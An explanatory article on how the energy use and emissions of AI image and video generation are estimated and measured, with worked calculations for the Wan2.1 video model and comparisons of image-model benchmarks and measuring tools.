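# The energy and computing cost of AI-generated images, video, music and games, and how it is measured

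## What is counted when a picture, clip or song is generated

Generating pictures, video clips, music and playable game scenes with AI takes computation, which uses electricity. Building a model uses a large amount once, and answering each request then uses a smaller amount for as long as people use the model. Most of this work happens in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with their own power and cooling equipment. Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), a study by a British climate consultancy, gives the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres of every kind used about 415 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. It is unknown how much of that went into generated media, because the published totals do not separate one type of AI use from another (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, *Measured from the feed*,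 2026). Anyone who wants a figure for a single image or song has to calculate it from the machines that made it, and careful calculations can give very different results depending on whether they include only a chip or the whole building.

### From prompt to finished output

A typed request for a five-second clip probably goes to a diffusion model, the design behind most current image and video generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in repeated passes, called denoising steps, until an image, clip or sound remains. Developers train the model by adding noise to real pictures and adjusting its neural network until it can reverse the process. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (Iyengar, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides image generation into text encoding, denoising and decoding, and video models go through the same three stages.

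The text encoder runs once, turning the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025) examines in detail Wan2.1, an open video model. Its encoder pads or cuts every prompt to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so in this model a long prompt takes no more computing than a short one.

Denoising takes most of the computation. To reduce it, the model works on a compressed version of the pixels, called the latent representation. In Wan2.1, each position in the compressed grid represents a block of 16 by 16 pixels across four frames. An 81-frame clip at 1280 × 720 contains about 75 million pixels, but its grid has only about 76,000 positions. The network processes the entire grid at every step, and a typical image generator takes 10 to 50 steps. Many models also use classifier-free guidance, which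 compares the network's results with and without the prompt and uses the difference to push the picture closer to the prompt. This requires running the network twice per step, so 50 steps take 100 passes.

A decoder finally expands the grid into full-size frames or, in a music model, into a sound wave. Like the encoder, it runs once.

The Carbon Trust notes that, for a given model and settings, a crowded scene takes no more energy to generate than an empty one. The amount of computation depends on the resolution, length and number of steps. Users can often choose the resolution and length, while the provider usually fixes the number of steps.

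Chatbots and some image and music generators instead build their output one token (a fragment of text, picture or sound) at a time, computing each from those before it. The energy they use therefore depends mainly on how many tokens they produce. A chatbot's token count is unknown until the answer ends, whereas a diffusion model's settings fix its workload before the first step.

### Computing work, power and energy

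These models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips originally designed for drawing computer graphics. A GPU performs many simple calculations at once, which is what neural networks need. Google also builds its own chips for this work, and the term "accelerator" covers both. Computing work is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A FLOP count doesn't measure electricity, because the same work can use more energy on an older or half-idle chip, though formulas exist for predicting energy use from the count.

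Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts, and energy is power multiplied by time. A one-watt device uses one joule per second and one watt-hour (Wh) per hour, so a watt-hour equals 3,600 joules. Household bills use the kilowatt-hour (kWh), which is 1,000 Wh. Delavande and colleagues ran the smaller version of Wan2.1 on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that draws at most about 700 watts, and one clip took 410 seconds. At full power, the GPU would use 700 × 410 = 287,000 joules, or 79.7 Wh, which is close to the 78.8 Wh that the chip's sensor recorded. Comparing studies can require this conversion because some laboratories, including Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, publish joules and others publish watt-hours.

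Training is the computation that builds a model, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce an output. The 78.8 Wh above is inference energy and excludes the energy Wan2.1's developers used to make the model.

### The system boundary

A system boundary is the list of equipment and activities whose energy a study counts. The usual boundaries fit inside one another.

The narrowest takes in the GPU alone. Researchers often stop there because the chip has a built-in power sensor that ordinary software can query.

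A wider count covers the whole server, adding the central processor, memory, network card and fans that the GPU needs to run. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies, says this host equipment typically uses 10–20% of a server's power. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which is about language models, makes a much larger allowance, multiplying GPU power by 1.74 to cover both the rest of the server and the other computing equipment around it.

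The data centre also uses energy for cooling and loses some in converting and distributing power. Analysts include this overhead through power usage effectiveness (PUE), which *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) defines as the total energy of the facility divided by the energy of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing adds 0.2 kWh of overhead. Operators also keep spare machines running for sudden demand and breakdowns. PUE does not count their energy as overhead, because an idle server is still computing equipment. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts idle machines separately.

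Embodied carbon is the emissions from making and disposing of hardware and buildings, which measurements of electricity use do not cover. A study that includes it has to spread these emissions over the equipment's working life and assign each output a share based on how long it used the machine.

The widest of the five boundaries also includes a share of training in each output's total. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) describes one approach, which divides the emissions from training by the number of requests the model will answer in its lifetime. Nobody knows that number in advance, and there are competing rules for dividing the emissions.

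Elsworth and colleagues exclude the user's phone or computer and the network that connects it to the data centre, as does the Carbon Trust. Coignion and colleagues include the provider's storage of finished videos but not their delivery to viewers.

Published figures rarely account fully for idle capacity or embodied carbon. In *TokWatt*, a database mostly of estimates for text, Bahi (2026) checked what 132 energy figures included. Of these, 127 included accelerators and 94 included facility overhead, but only one fully counted idle capacity, and no per-task figure included embodied carbon.

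### From a GPU reading to grams of CO2

Multiplying the electricity used by its carbon intensity gives the emissions. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour, in grams or kilograms of CO2 equivalent, which counts other gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. It varies by hour and with the local mix of coal, gas, nuclear and renewable power. The Carbon Trust uses averages of 0.410 kg per kWh for the United States, 0.222 for the United Kingdom and 0.064 for France.

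The Wan2.1 clip, an example of the whole chain, lasts 5.4 seconds and has 81 frames at 1280 × 720, generated in 50 denoising steps. The figures in the table are for an assumed data centre on the US grid with a PUE of 1.1.

| What the figure covers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU alone | sensor reading | 78.8 Wh |
| GPU, processor and memory | + 7.4 Wh + 4.3 Wh | 90.5 Wh |
| Data centre | × 1.1 | 99.6 Wh |
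| Emissions from that electricity | × 0.410 g per Wh | 40.8 g |
| With embodied carbon | + 1.5 g | 42.3 g |
| With a share of training | + 4.1 to 40.8 g | 46 to 83 g |

The GPU figure is measured, but the memory figure is a rule of thumb in the measuring software, and the server row leaves out fans and network equipment. Replacing the server row with the factor of 1.74 from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* would raise the data-centre total from 99.6 to about 151 Wh, and the emissions from electricity to 62 g, for the same clip on the same chip. Neither total includes idle machines.

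The 1.5 g of embodied carbon was calculated by applying the same work's allowance of 13 g per GPU-hour, which assumes a four-year life, to 410 seconds. Manufacturers do not publish the underlying data, but the allowance can be roughly checked. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) estimates about 200 kg for making one recent card, and finds that eight cards have about as much impact as the rest of their server. Spread over every hour of four years, 200 kg is 5.7 g an hour, and doubling it to include the rest of the server gives 11.4 g, close to the 13 g allowance. A card that stood idle half the time would have twice as much embodied carbon per hour of work.

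The training row is an assumption, because the Carbon Trust had no disclosed figures for video models. It tried adding 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 times the inference emissions, and the table uses the lowest and highest of these.

Moving the same computation to France would cut the emissions from electricity from 40.8 g to 6.4 g. Energy use would stay at 99.6 Wh. Embodied carbon would also stay the same, but its share of total emissions, excluding training, would rise from under 4% to about a fifth. The result also depends on the accounting method. Elsworth and colleagues report "market-based" emissions, which are adjusted for the renewable electricity Google buys, while location-based emissions use the average for the grid where the servers are. Energy is therefore the better quantity for comparing models, and emissions figures should be reported with the grid and accounting method used.

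### Where the figures come from

The easiest way to estimate energy use is to calculate it. An analyst works out the FLOPs from a model's size and structure, then converts them to energy using the speed and power of a chip. This requires no access to the machine and can cover settings that nobody has run. However, companies often withhold the details needed for the calculation, and Kim and colleagues warn that such estimates are very sensitive to their assumptions and that errors accumulate.

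Researchers can measure energy use, rather than estimate it from assumptions, by running an open model on a known GPU and recording the power. Iyengar and colleagues generated one image at a time and subtracted the power the GPU draws when idle. Chung and colleagues had the GPU process requests in batches, as a commercial service might, and divided each batch's energy by the number of requests. Both studies counted only the GPU's energy. Kim and colleagues explain that chip sensors break down energy use by component but miss some loads, while a meter on the rack or the building records more of the total but cannot easily assign it to one task. Outsiders cannot measure closed commercial models this way because they cannot run them on their own machines.

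Company disclosures could in principle fill that gap, because only the operator has readings from the machines that serve real customers. Elsworth and colleagues, all at Google, measured the energy used by text prompts from the power supplies of servers in the company's fleet, including real workloads and idle time. Companies have disclosed very little about video. The Carbon Trust asked all the leading developers for data or methods and received no substantive reply.

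Outside researchers have instead tried to estimate the energy use of whole services. Coignion and colleagues collected the public feed of Sora, OpenAI's since-discontinued video service, for 54 days, and tracked the count of generated videos on the home page of HeyGen, another provider. They added the output that six other companies had announced, then multiplied the total by a modelled estimate of the energy used per clip. Researchers using this approach can count some of the videos but can't observe the machines that generate them. Coignion and colleagues also relied on a single published figure to adjust their estimate from a research model to an efficient commercial one.

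Studies of whole productions start from a finished advertisement or scene and count everything that went into it, including rejected clips, enlargement to a higher resolution and the artists' own computers. The Carbon Trust did this for one scene of a streaming series, using metered electricity for the studio's workstations and estimates for generation in the cloud. The BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify paid for the report. Such a study can show how many attempts a usable shot took, which test-bench measurements cannot, but it describes only one production, and any uncertainty in the energy of each clip carries over into the total.

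## Predicting energy from the number of calculations

Because a diffusion model's settings fix its workload, an analyst can count the FLOPs a picture or clip needs without generating it, then convert them to energy in two steps:

time = FLOPs ÷ sustained speed

energy = time × power

The method works only if speed and power stay roughly constant, which they don't in many computing jobs. A GPU has to fetch values from memory before it can multiply them. A job is "memory-bound" if the GPU uses each value in so few operations that its arithmetic units are idle much of the time, and "compute-bound" if it uses each value in enough operations to keep them busy. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a job must perform about 295 FLOPs per byte fetched to keep the arithmetic units busy.

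Chatbots are often limited by memory speed rather than calculation speed, because they produce text one token at a time and must reload the network's stored values for each token. A diffusion model works on the whole picture or clip at once. Delavande and colleagues calculate that the two main parts of a video network become compute-bound (limited by calculation speed) on an H100 once the compressed grid has more than 295 and 590 positions respectively, and a five-second clip has tens of thousands.

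Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, found that the image model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew close to the GPU's maximum power, while the language model Llama 3.1 70B drew much less. Analysts often estimate energy by multiplying running time by the GPU's rated maximum power. This method overstated the energy use of one small language model by a factor of 4.1, but the error is much smaller for a diffusion model running near the maximum.

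### A formula for one video model

Delavande and colleagues built their formula for WAN2.1-T2V-1.3B, the smaller Wan2.1 model. The "1.3B" stands for 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The network treats each position in the compressed grid as a token, so the first quantity to work out is the number of tokens, ℓ. For a clip H pixels high, W pixels wide and T frames long:

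ℓ = (1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16)

The developers' technical report, *Wan* (2025), explains the divisors. A compressor shrinks height and width eightfold and groups the frames in fours, keeping the first frame separate. The network then merges the result into patches of 2 by 2, so height and width each shrink sixteenfold in total.

The network is a transformer, a stack of layers that all have the same structure. It represents each token as a list of d numbers, and each layer does three things to those lists.

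Self-attention compares every token with every other, which helps the network keep an object consistent across the picture and from frame to frame. Comparing all the pairs takes 2ℓ²d FLOPs, and combining the tokens according to the results takes another 2ℓ²d. Preparing the lists and processing the output adds 8ℓd². Cross-attention then compares the video tokens with the 512 tokens of the prompt. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately, which takes 16ℓd² FLOPs in total.

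Only the number of comparisons between video tokens grows with the square of ℓ. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples these comparisons and doubles nearly all the other work. This is why increasing a video's resolution or length takes so much more computation.

The number of calculations needed to generate a clip is the number in one layer multiplied by the number of layers, the number of denoising steps, and 2 for classifier-free guidance. Each extra step repeats the same calculations, so the total rises linearly with the number of steps.

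To convert FLOPs into time, Delavande and colleagues needed the chip's sustained speed. They ran the model at many settings, fitted a line relating the measured times to the calculated FLOPs, and found that the H100 sustained about 451 trillion FLOPs per second, 45.6% of its theoretical peak. They took the chip's power draw to be its maximum, 700 watts.

### The default clip, worked through

For the default clip (1280 × 720 pixels, 81 frames, 50 steps), the formula gives 21.25 × 45 × 80 = 76,500 tokens. The paper's appendix sets d at 2,048 and the number of layers at 32. With guidance, generating the clip takes 100 passes through the network, or 3,200 passes through individual layers.

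| Operation | FLOPs per layer and pass | FLOPs for the clip (quadrillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention: comparing and combining tokens | 4ℓ²d | 153.4 | 84% |
| Self-attention: preparation and output | 8ℓd² | 8.2 | 4% |
| Cross-attention with the prompt | 4ℓd² + smaller terms | 5.2 | 3% |
| Feed-forward block | 16ℓd² | 16.4 | 9% |
| Total | | 183.2 | 100% |

The text encoder and the decoder add well under 1%. Dividing 183.2 quadrillion FLOPs by 451 trillion per second gives 406 seconds, which at 700 watts is 79.0 Wh. The measured values for the GPU were 410 seconds and 78.8 Wh, so the formula underestimates time by about 1% and overestimates energy by about 0.3%. The energy error is smaller because the chip averaged about 692 watts, and overestimating the power nearly cancels underestimating the time.

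This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Delavande and colleagues fitted the efficiency to their own measurements of this model, so the predictions were bound to be roughly the right size. A better test is whether they stay accurate as the settings change.

The constants in the appendix also describe a network of about 2.1 billion parameters, but Wan-AI's *Wan2.1-VACE-1.3B* (2025), a page by the model's developers, lists the 1.3B network as having 30 layers and a width of 1,536, with a somewhat larger feed-forward block. With the developers' figures and 75,600 tokens (the exact count when the first frame is kept separate), the clip needs about 125 quadrillion FLOPs, 32% fewer. An efficiency of about 0.31 would then match the measured time.

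This barely changes the predictions for this model, because a lower efficiency offsets a lower FLOP count. It matters to anyone who borrows the figure of 0.456 as a property of the H100 and applies it to another model. (The appendix also prints the chip's peak speed a thousand times too high. The main text has the right value.)

### How well it predicts other settings

Delavande and colleagues varied one setting at a time on a single H100, with two warm-up runs and five measured runs for each configuration. They report these mean percentage errors:

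| Setting varied | Range | Error in energy | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 256 × 256 to 3520 × 1980 | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Frames | 4 to 100 | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| Denoising steps | 1 to 200 | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The effect of the number of steps is the easiest to predict, because each step repeats the same calculation. Chung and colleagues' 2025 benchmark also found energy rising in a straight line with the number of steps, using a different model, Stable Diffusion XL, on an older chip, the A100. Resolution and length are harder to predict because they change the size of the calculation, which affects how efficiently the chip runs. An error of 12% is still small compared with the differences the formula is meant to predict, which reach a factor of thousands across this range of resolutions.

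The paper describes growth with resolution and length as quadratic, and says that doubling the height, width or number of frames takes about four times the computation. That is exact only if comparing tokens makes up all the work. In this model the comparisons overtake everything else at about 15,000 tokens. Applying the paper's formula and constants to 81-frame clips at several resolutions shows the transition:

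| Resolution | Tokens | Share of work that grows with the square | Predicted GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 5,440 | 27% | 1.3 Wh |
| 832 × 480 | 33,150 | 69% | 18 Wh |
| 1280 × 720 | 76,500 | 84% | 79 Wh |
| 1920 × 1080 | 172,125 | 92% | 364 Wh |
| 3520 × 1980 | 578,531 | 97% | 3,880 Wh |

At the default setting, doubling the height alone multiplies the work by about 3.7, and doubling both height and width multiplies it by 14 (the paper's rule gives 16). At 256 × 256, doubling the height multiplies it by only about 2.5. The second row matters because Wan-AI recommends 480p for this model, which it trained little at 720p. Moving from 720p to 480p cuts the number of pixels by 57% and the energy by 77%.

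By the formula, a clip's energy use also rises faster than its length. A single clip of 161 frames, roughly twice the default length, would need about 274 Wh, while two separate 81-frame clips would need 158 Wh. The 161-frame figure is an extrapolation, since the tests stopped at 100 frames.

*Wan* gives the same kind of formula for the amount of computation in training, with one term proportional to the number of tokens and another proportional to the square of that number. At a million tokens, attention takes up to 95% of the training time.

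### A scaling law for images

Iyengar and colleagues, who presented their work at the FAccT conference in June 2026, wanted a formula that would carry over from one image model to another. They borrowed the form of the "scaling laws" that researchers use to relate a language model's performance to the computation spent on training it. In their version, energy E depends on the FLOPs F raised to a power α:

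log E = log A + α log F + precision term + GPU term + β log(HW/256)

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so ordinary linear regression can find the unknown values. Without the logarithms, energy equals a constant A, times F to the power α, times a correction for each of the other terms. The precision term accounts for the switch from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, and the GPU term accounts for the switch from an A100 to another chip. The last term allows energy per FLOP to vary with image size. F already includes the doubling for guidance.

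If α is 1, twice the FLOPs take twice the energy, as expected of compute-bound work.

The team tested four open models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion parameters), Flux.1 [dev] (12 billion) and Qwen-Image (20 billion) are transformers. Stable Diffusion 2 is much smaller and uses an older design, the U-Net, which relies heavily on convolutions (operations on small neighbourhoods of the image). The team ran the models on a data-centre GPU, the A100, and two workstation GPUs, the RTX A4000 and RTX A6000 Ada. The tests used 10 to 50 steps and resolutions from 256 × 256 to 1024 × 1024 pixels, with guidance on or off. The team ran the complete set of tests only on the A100.

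On the A100, the formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of energy within each of three models. The fitted value of α was 0.989 for Flux, 0.969 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.992 for Qwen. Switching Flux to 32-bit numbers raised its energy use more than sevenfold.

Part of this success was easy to achieve, though. The team predicted the energy of whole runs of 25, 50 or 100 images. Some runs made 40 times as many passes through the network as others, because they differed in the number of images, the number of steps and the use of guidance. Any formula that gave each pass a fixed energy would predict most of the resulting variation in energy.

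Changing the resolution is a harder test of the prediction because it changes the number of calculations in each pass. In the 50-step Flux runs with 16-bit numbers and guidance, going from 256 × 256 to 1024 × 1024 multiplied the pixels by 16 but the energy by only 5.8. Most of this difference arises because Flux processes 512 text tokens along with the image tokens at both sizes, so the total rises only sixfold, from 768 to 4,608. By the paper's formulas, comparing tokens makes up only about a tenth of the calculations even at the larger size. Images of this size have too few tokens to show more than a little of the steep growth in energy seen in video.

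Qwen's prompts averaged only 12 tokens, so its total token count rose about 15 times over the same range, but its energy use rose only 7.4 times. The small images used about twice as much energy per FLOP as the large ones. Iyengar and colleagues suspect that memory traffic limits the chip when it generates small images. Calculations by Delavande and colleagues fit this explanation. On an A100, the feed-forward block becomes compute-bound at about 312 tokens, and a 256 × 256 Qwen image is below that threshold, with 268.

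### Transfer to models outside the fit

Iyengar and colleagues tested whether the formula could predict a model's energy use without measurements from that model. They fitted it to two of the three transformer models and used it to predict the energy use of the third, in all three combinations. The predictions followed the measurements closely, except for Qwen at 256 × 256, where they were too low. The other two models lose less efficiency on small images, so a formula fitted to them could not include the correction Qwen needed.

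The team also used the transformer results to predict the U-Net's energy use. The correlation between predicted and measured energy stayed above 0.9, so the formula can rank configurations by energy use. The predictions were less precise, however, so the formula is less reliable for estimating the watt-hours of any one configuration.

Using the formula for a new GPU requires at least some measurement, because each chip has its own correction, which can only be found by running something on that chip. For the A6000, the correction was 36% more energy than the A100 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 57% more with Flux, so it also depends on the model. The paper reports A4000 results only for Stable Diffusion 2.

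A chip's peak speed is a poor substitute for measuring energy use, because faster chips often draw more power. Chung and colleagues (2026) compared the H100 with its successor, the B200, under the same limits on generation time. The B200's median energy saving was 15% for images and 4% for video.

### Single requests and unoptimised code

Both formulas come from tests that generated one output at a time, but a service that batches requests can use the chip more fully. A GPU draws some power however busy it is, and Chung and colleagues point out that an underused chip wastes part of it. They found that larger batches cut language models' energy per token by a factor of three to five. They also criticise Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, a widely used public ranking, for testing every model on single requests, which inflates the energy figures.

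The saving is probably much smaller for video, because a single 720p clip already keeps an H100 near its maximum power, leaving little spare capacity for a second request. The potential saving is larger for small images, for which the image formula is also least accurate.

The software matters at least as much. Delavande and colleagues used the public Hugging Face version of Wan2.1, which lacks several of the developers' own optimisations, including caching. Attention results change little from one denoising step to the next, so the program can calculate them every few steps and reuse them in between. It can also skip some of the extra passes that guidance requires. *Wan* reports that caching made the larger, 14-billion-parameter model 1.62 times faster, and that using 8-bit numbers for attention made it at least 1.27 times faster again.

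If both gains applied in full to the smaller model at the same power, the default clip would take about 200 seconds and use about 38 Wh, half the predicted figure. Caching also breaks the formula's assumption that every step takes the same amount of computation, so an analyst would have to know which steps the program skips.

### Closed models

Iyengar and colleagues suggest that their method could estimate the energy of closed commercial models, because it works from a description of the model without running it. But none of the four models they tested was closed, and outsiders usually don't know how many layers a closed model has, how wide they are, how many steps it runs, or which chip and optimisations it uses.

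The number of parameters alone is not enough to predict a model's energy use. In the 2026 tests by Chung and colleagues, an image model with 1.5 billion parameters used more energy than one with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps to the larger model's 28.

Even the token count of a finished clip is uncertain without knowing how the model compresses video. *Wan* compares several open systems, most of which, like Wan2.1, shrink height and width by a factor of 8 and group frames in fours. One, Step Video, shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 and groups frames in eights. If two models differed only in this, the one with Step Video's compression would have about an eighth as many tokens for the same clip, and comparing the tokens with one another would take about one sixty-fourth of the work. An outsider who guessed the compression wrong could therefore misestimate the number of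 calculations by more than a factor of ten, before making any assumption about the hardware.

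## Images: measurements on test machines

Researchers who run an open model on a known computer don't have to guess its design. Since 2023, they have measured dozens of image generators this way and found energy use from under 0.1 Wh to more than 11 Wh per image. Much of that range comes from differences between the models, but image sizes, number formats and measuring instruments also contribute.

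### Counters, software and wall meters

Nvidia's GPUs contain the power sensor closest to the computation and report its readings through a software interface called NVML. According to *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions* (2025), a survey of measuring tools, the readings cover the whole board. To calculate a job's energy use, a program can read the power at short intervals, multiply each reading by the length of the interval and add up the results. Newer cards also keep a running total of the energy they have used, so the program can subtract the total before the job from the total after it.

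The 2025 benchmark by Chung and colleagues used Zeus, a software library from the same research group, to take its measurements. A program sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish, so a reading taken too early misses part of the job. The group warned in its ML.ENERGY Newsletter in March 2026 that short workloads and back-to-back trials are hard to measure accurately. A fast image generator can finish a picture in under a second, and a chip still warm from the previous trial draws more power for the same work.

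CodeCarbon, a free program common in academic studies, covers more of the computer. It reads the GPU's power from NVML and adds the power of the main processor and memory, often using rated or fixed values for those two. When it can't read the hardware directly, it assumes half the rated power, according to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on AI in education research.

A meter between the plug and the socket records all the electricity the machine draws, including what its fans use and what is lost in its power supply. *Sustainability and Computing* describes external meters as the most accurate option, but they require physical access to the hardware, which customers renting a cloud server don't have.

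### How far software readings fall below the meter

*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) compared CodeCarbon with a basic household energy meter, using a camera to read the meter's display. A workstation with a consumer graphics card (Nvidia RTX 4090) ran 30 image classifiers, which label existing pictures, and 20 language models. CodeCarbon captured the differences between models fairly well but consistently read 20–30% below the meter, so correcting its readings means adding 25–43%.

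Fischer tested only one computer and no image generators, so these percentages are a rough guide for images. An older comparison, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), suggests that the error also varies from job to job. CodeCarbon recorded 96% of the metered energy in one experiment on a research cluster and 80% in another. CarbonTracker, a similar program, recorded 66% and 64%.

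Fischer also tested the cruder method of multiplying running time by rated power. Fischer's estimates ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high, whereas those of Chung and colleagues were nearly always too high. These results are compatible because Chung and colleagues compared an estimate based on the GPU's rating with the energy used by the GPU alone, while Fischer compared an estimate based on the ratings of the GPU and processor with the electricity used by the whole computer. Fischer also entered 300 watts for a card that Nvidia rates at 450, which probably explains some of the underestimates for large models.

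### Doubling the GPU's energy

Many image studies measure only the GPU's energy use, and a common way to estimate the whole server's use is to double that figure. *We did the math on AI's energy footprint* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) applied this rule to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Generating one image took 1,141 joules (0.32 Wh) on the GPU, which gave an estimated total of 2,282 joules (0.63 Wh).

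The doubling rule is at the high end of the available evidence. Chung and colleagues cite an estimate that GPUs account for 50–70% of the power provisioned in a data centre running AI services. Doubling corresponds to a 50% share. At 70%, the multiplier would be 1.43 and the image would take about 1,630 joules. Provisioned power is also the capacity an operator sets aside, not the energy the equipment uses. For the Wan2.1 clip, adding the processor and memory (but not fans or network equipment) raised the GPU figure by only 15%.

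Doubling the GPU figure probably overstates the total for a diffusion model, which keeps the GPU busy while the rest of the server does little work. If the doubling is based on the GPU's share of data-centre power, it already includes some of the building's overhead, so multiplying by PUE as well risks counting cooling twice.

### The 2023 survey and the AI Energy Score

Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell carried out the first broad comparison in *Power Hungry Processing* (2023; presented at FAccT 2024). They tested 88 models on a range of tasks, with 1,000 inferences per task. Image generation used the most energy, with a mean of 2.9 Wh per image and a median of 1.35 Wh. The mean is higher because a few models used far more than the rest. The least efficient used 11.49 Wh per image, which the paper equates to about half a phone charge.

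These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They describe models from 2023 or earlier running on an older chip, the A100, and later tests of the same models have given much lower results. The difference is clearest for Stable Diffusion XL, which took 11.41 Wh per image in the 2023 study and 1.64 Wh in the AI Energy Score, a Hugging Face ranking. Chung and colleagues criticise that ranking for testing single requests.

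In *How do these numbers compare to the findings of Sasha Luccioni's paper*, a master's student posting as cisfer asked the project why its figure for the same model differed from the paper's by a factor of seven. The project replied that the earlier study had used each model's default settings and so made much larger images, while the ranking fixed the image size. It attributed the rest to hardware and set-up. Another participant said that the H100 does about twice as many calculations per joule as the A100. If that applied in full, image size and everything else would account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. Some of that may come from the measuring tools, since CodeCarbon can include the processor and memory, while the ranking counts only the GPU.

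For the ranking, the AI Energy Score team runs each model on an H100 with 1,000 prompts, repeats the test ten times and averages the results. The image models use 32-bit numbers, the software's default. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the energy use of a commercial service that uses 16-bit numbers, since Iyengar and colleagues found a sevenfold difference between the two formats with Flux.

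The AI Energy Score table lists twelve image models, all tested in February 2025. These are seven of them:

| Model | GPU energy per image | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsua Diffusion One | 0.187 Wh | 5 stars |
| SD Turbo | 0.190 Wh | 5 stars |
| LCM Dreamshaper v7 | 0.322 Wh | 5 stars |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.386 Wh | 5 stars |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.534 Wh | 4 stars |
| Stable Cascade | 1.214 Wh | 2 stars |
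| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.640 Wh | 1 star |

The star ratings are much coarser than the measurements. They divide the range between the lowest and highest figures into five equal bands, and Stable Diffusion XL widens that range so much that seven of the twelve models get five stars. SDXL Turbo has the same rating as Mitsua Diffusion One but uses twice the energy. The ranking includes many language models tested in December 2025, but its image table has no newer generators such as Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Qwen-Image.

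### A 46-fold spread among 17 models

Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of an Image*, used CodeCarbon to measure the energy use of 17 image models on an RTX 4090. The median energy per image ranged from 0.086 Wh for the most efficient model to 4.08 Wh for the least, which the paper gives as a 46-fold difference. Fischer's workstation had the same graphics card, so CodeCarbon may well have underestimated energy use here by a similar percentage. Correcting for this would raise both values but barely change the ratio between them.

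The length and content of the prompt made no statistically significant difference, as expected of diffusion models.

The team also scored the images with standard automatic measures of quality, and found only a weak link between quality and energy use. Some of the highest-scoring models were also among the most efficient, so higher energy use doesn't guarantee a better image. But these scores capture only part of what people want from a picture, so an efficient model may not suit every purpose.

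In 2026 tests by Chung and colleagues, energy use varied 20-fold among image models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, each in its most efficient configuration on a B200 GPU. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion.

The larger number of denoising steps can't fully explain this. Hunyuan-DiT runs 50 steps instead of 28, or 1.8 times as many, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 5.4 times as many parameters. If energy were proportional to parameters multiplied by steps, Hunyuan-DiT would use about a third as much as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Some other feature of the model or its software must therefore add a good deal of energy.

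The 20-fold and 46-fold spreads are not directly comparable because Chung and colleagues searched for each model's best batch size and number of GPUs, which removes some avoidable waste. Configuration can considerably affect energy use even for one model. In their 2025 tests of Stable Diffusion 2.1, under a limit of five seconds per image, the most efficient setting took 3.63 seconds and used 21% less energy than the fastest one.

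### Why results differ on resolution

Bertazzini and colleagues report that doubling the resolution multiplied energy use by 1.3 to 4.7, depending on the model. "Doubling" presumably means doubling both height and width, which gives four times as many pixels. A 4.7-fold increase would be hard to explain if only the number of pixels had doubled, because even the work that grows with the square of that number would have risen just fourfold.

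Iyengar and colleagues measured increases between 256 × 256 and 1024 × 1024 that average 2.4 times per doubling for Flux and 2.7 times for Qwen-Image, both within the same range.

These results need not agree, because no single multiplier applies to every model and image size. Energy rises more slowly than the number of pixels while an image is too small to use the chip's full capacity, and faster once attention, which compares positions in the image, makes up most of the computation. The sizes at which these changes happen depend on how much each model compresses the image and how much attention it uses.

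A figure per image therefore means little without the image size. Chung and colleagues suggest that generating a small image and enlarging it with a separate model may use less energy than generating the large image directly.

### Why results differ on quantization

Quantization saves memory by storing or processing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Bertazzini and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization made most of their image models less efficient, although people often assume that it saves energy. Their result seems to conflict with the gains from shorter numbers in Flux (16 bits instead of 32) and Wan2.1 (8-bit attention).

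The effect depends on what the chip does with the shorter numbers. A modern GPU has circuits that multiply 16-bit numbers directly, so moving from 32 to 16 bits speeds up the arithmetic. With 8 bits, the software can multiply the numbers directly, which is faster but needs extra operations to convert and rescale the values. Or it can store the model in 8 bits and convert it back to 16 before each multiplication, which adds work without making the arithmetic faster.

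Storing numbers compactly helps a memory-bound chatbot, but a compute-bound image model gains little from it, and the work of converting the numbers may outweigh that gain. This probably explains the result on the RTX 4090, though confirming it would require measuring the conversions separately.

Chung and colleagues measured the trade-off in language models, using an 8-bit format called FP8. With 8 to 16 requests in a batch, FP8 used more energy than 16-bit numbers in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. With 65 to 256 requests, it used the same or less energy in all twelve comparisons, with a median saving of 11%. They explain that small batches underuse the chip, so the faster arithmetic can't make up for the extra work of converting between formats.

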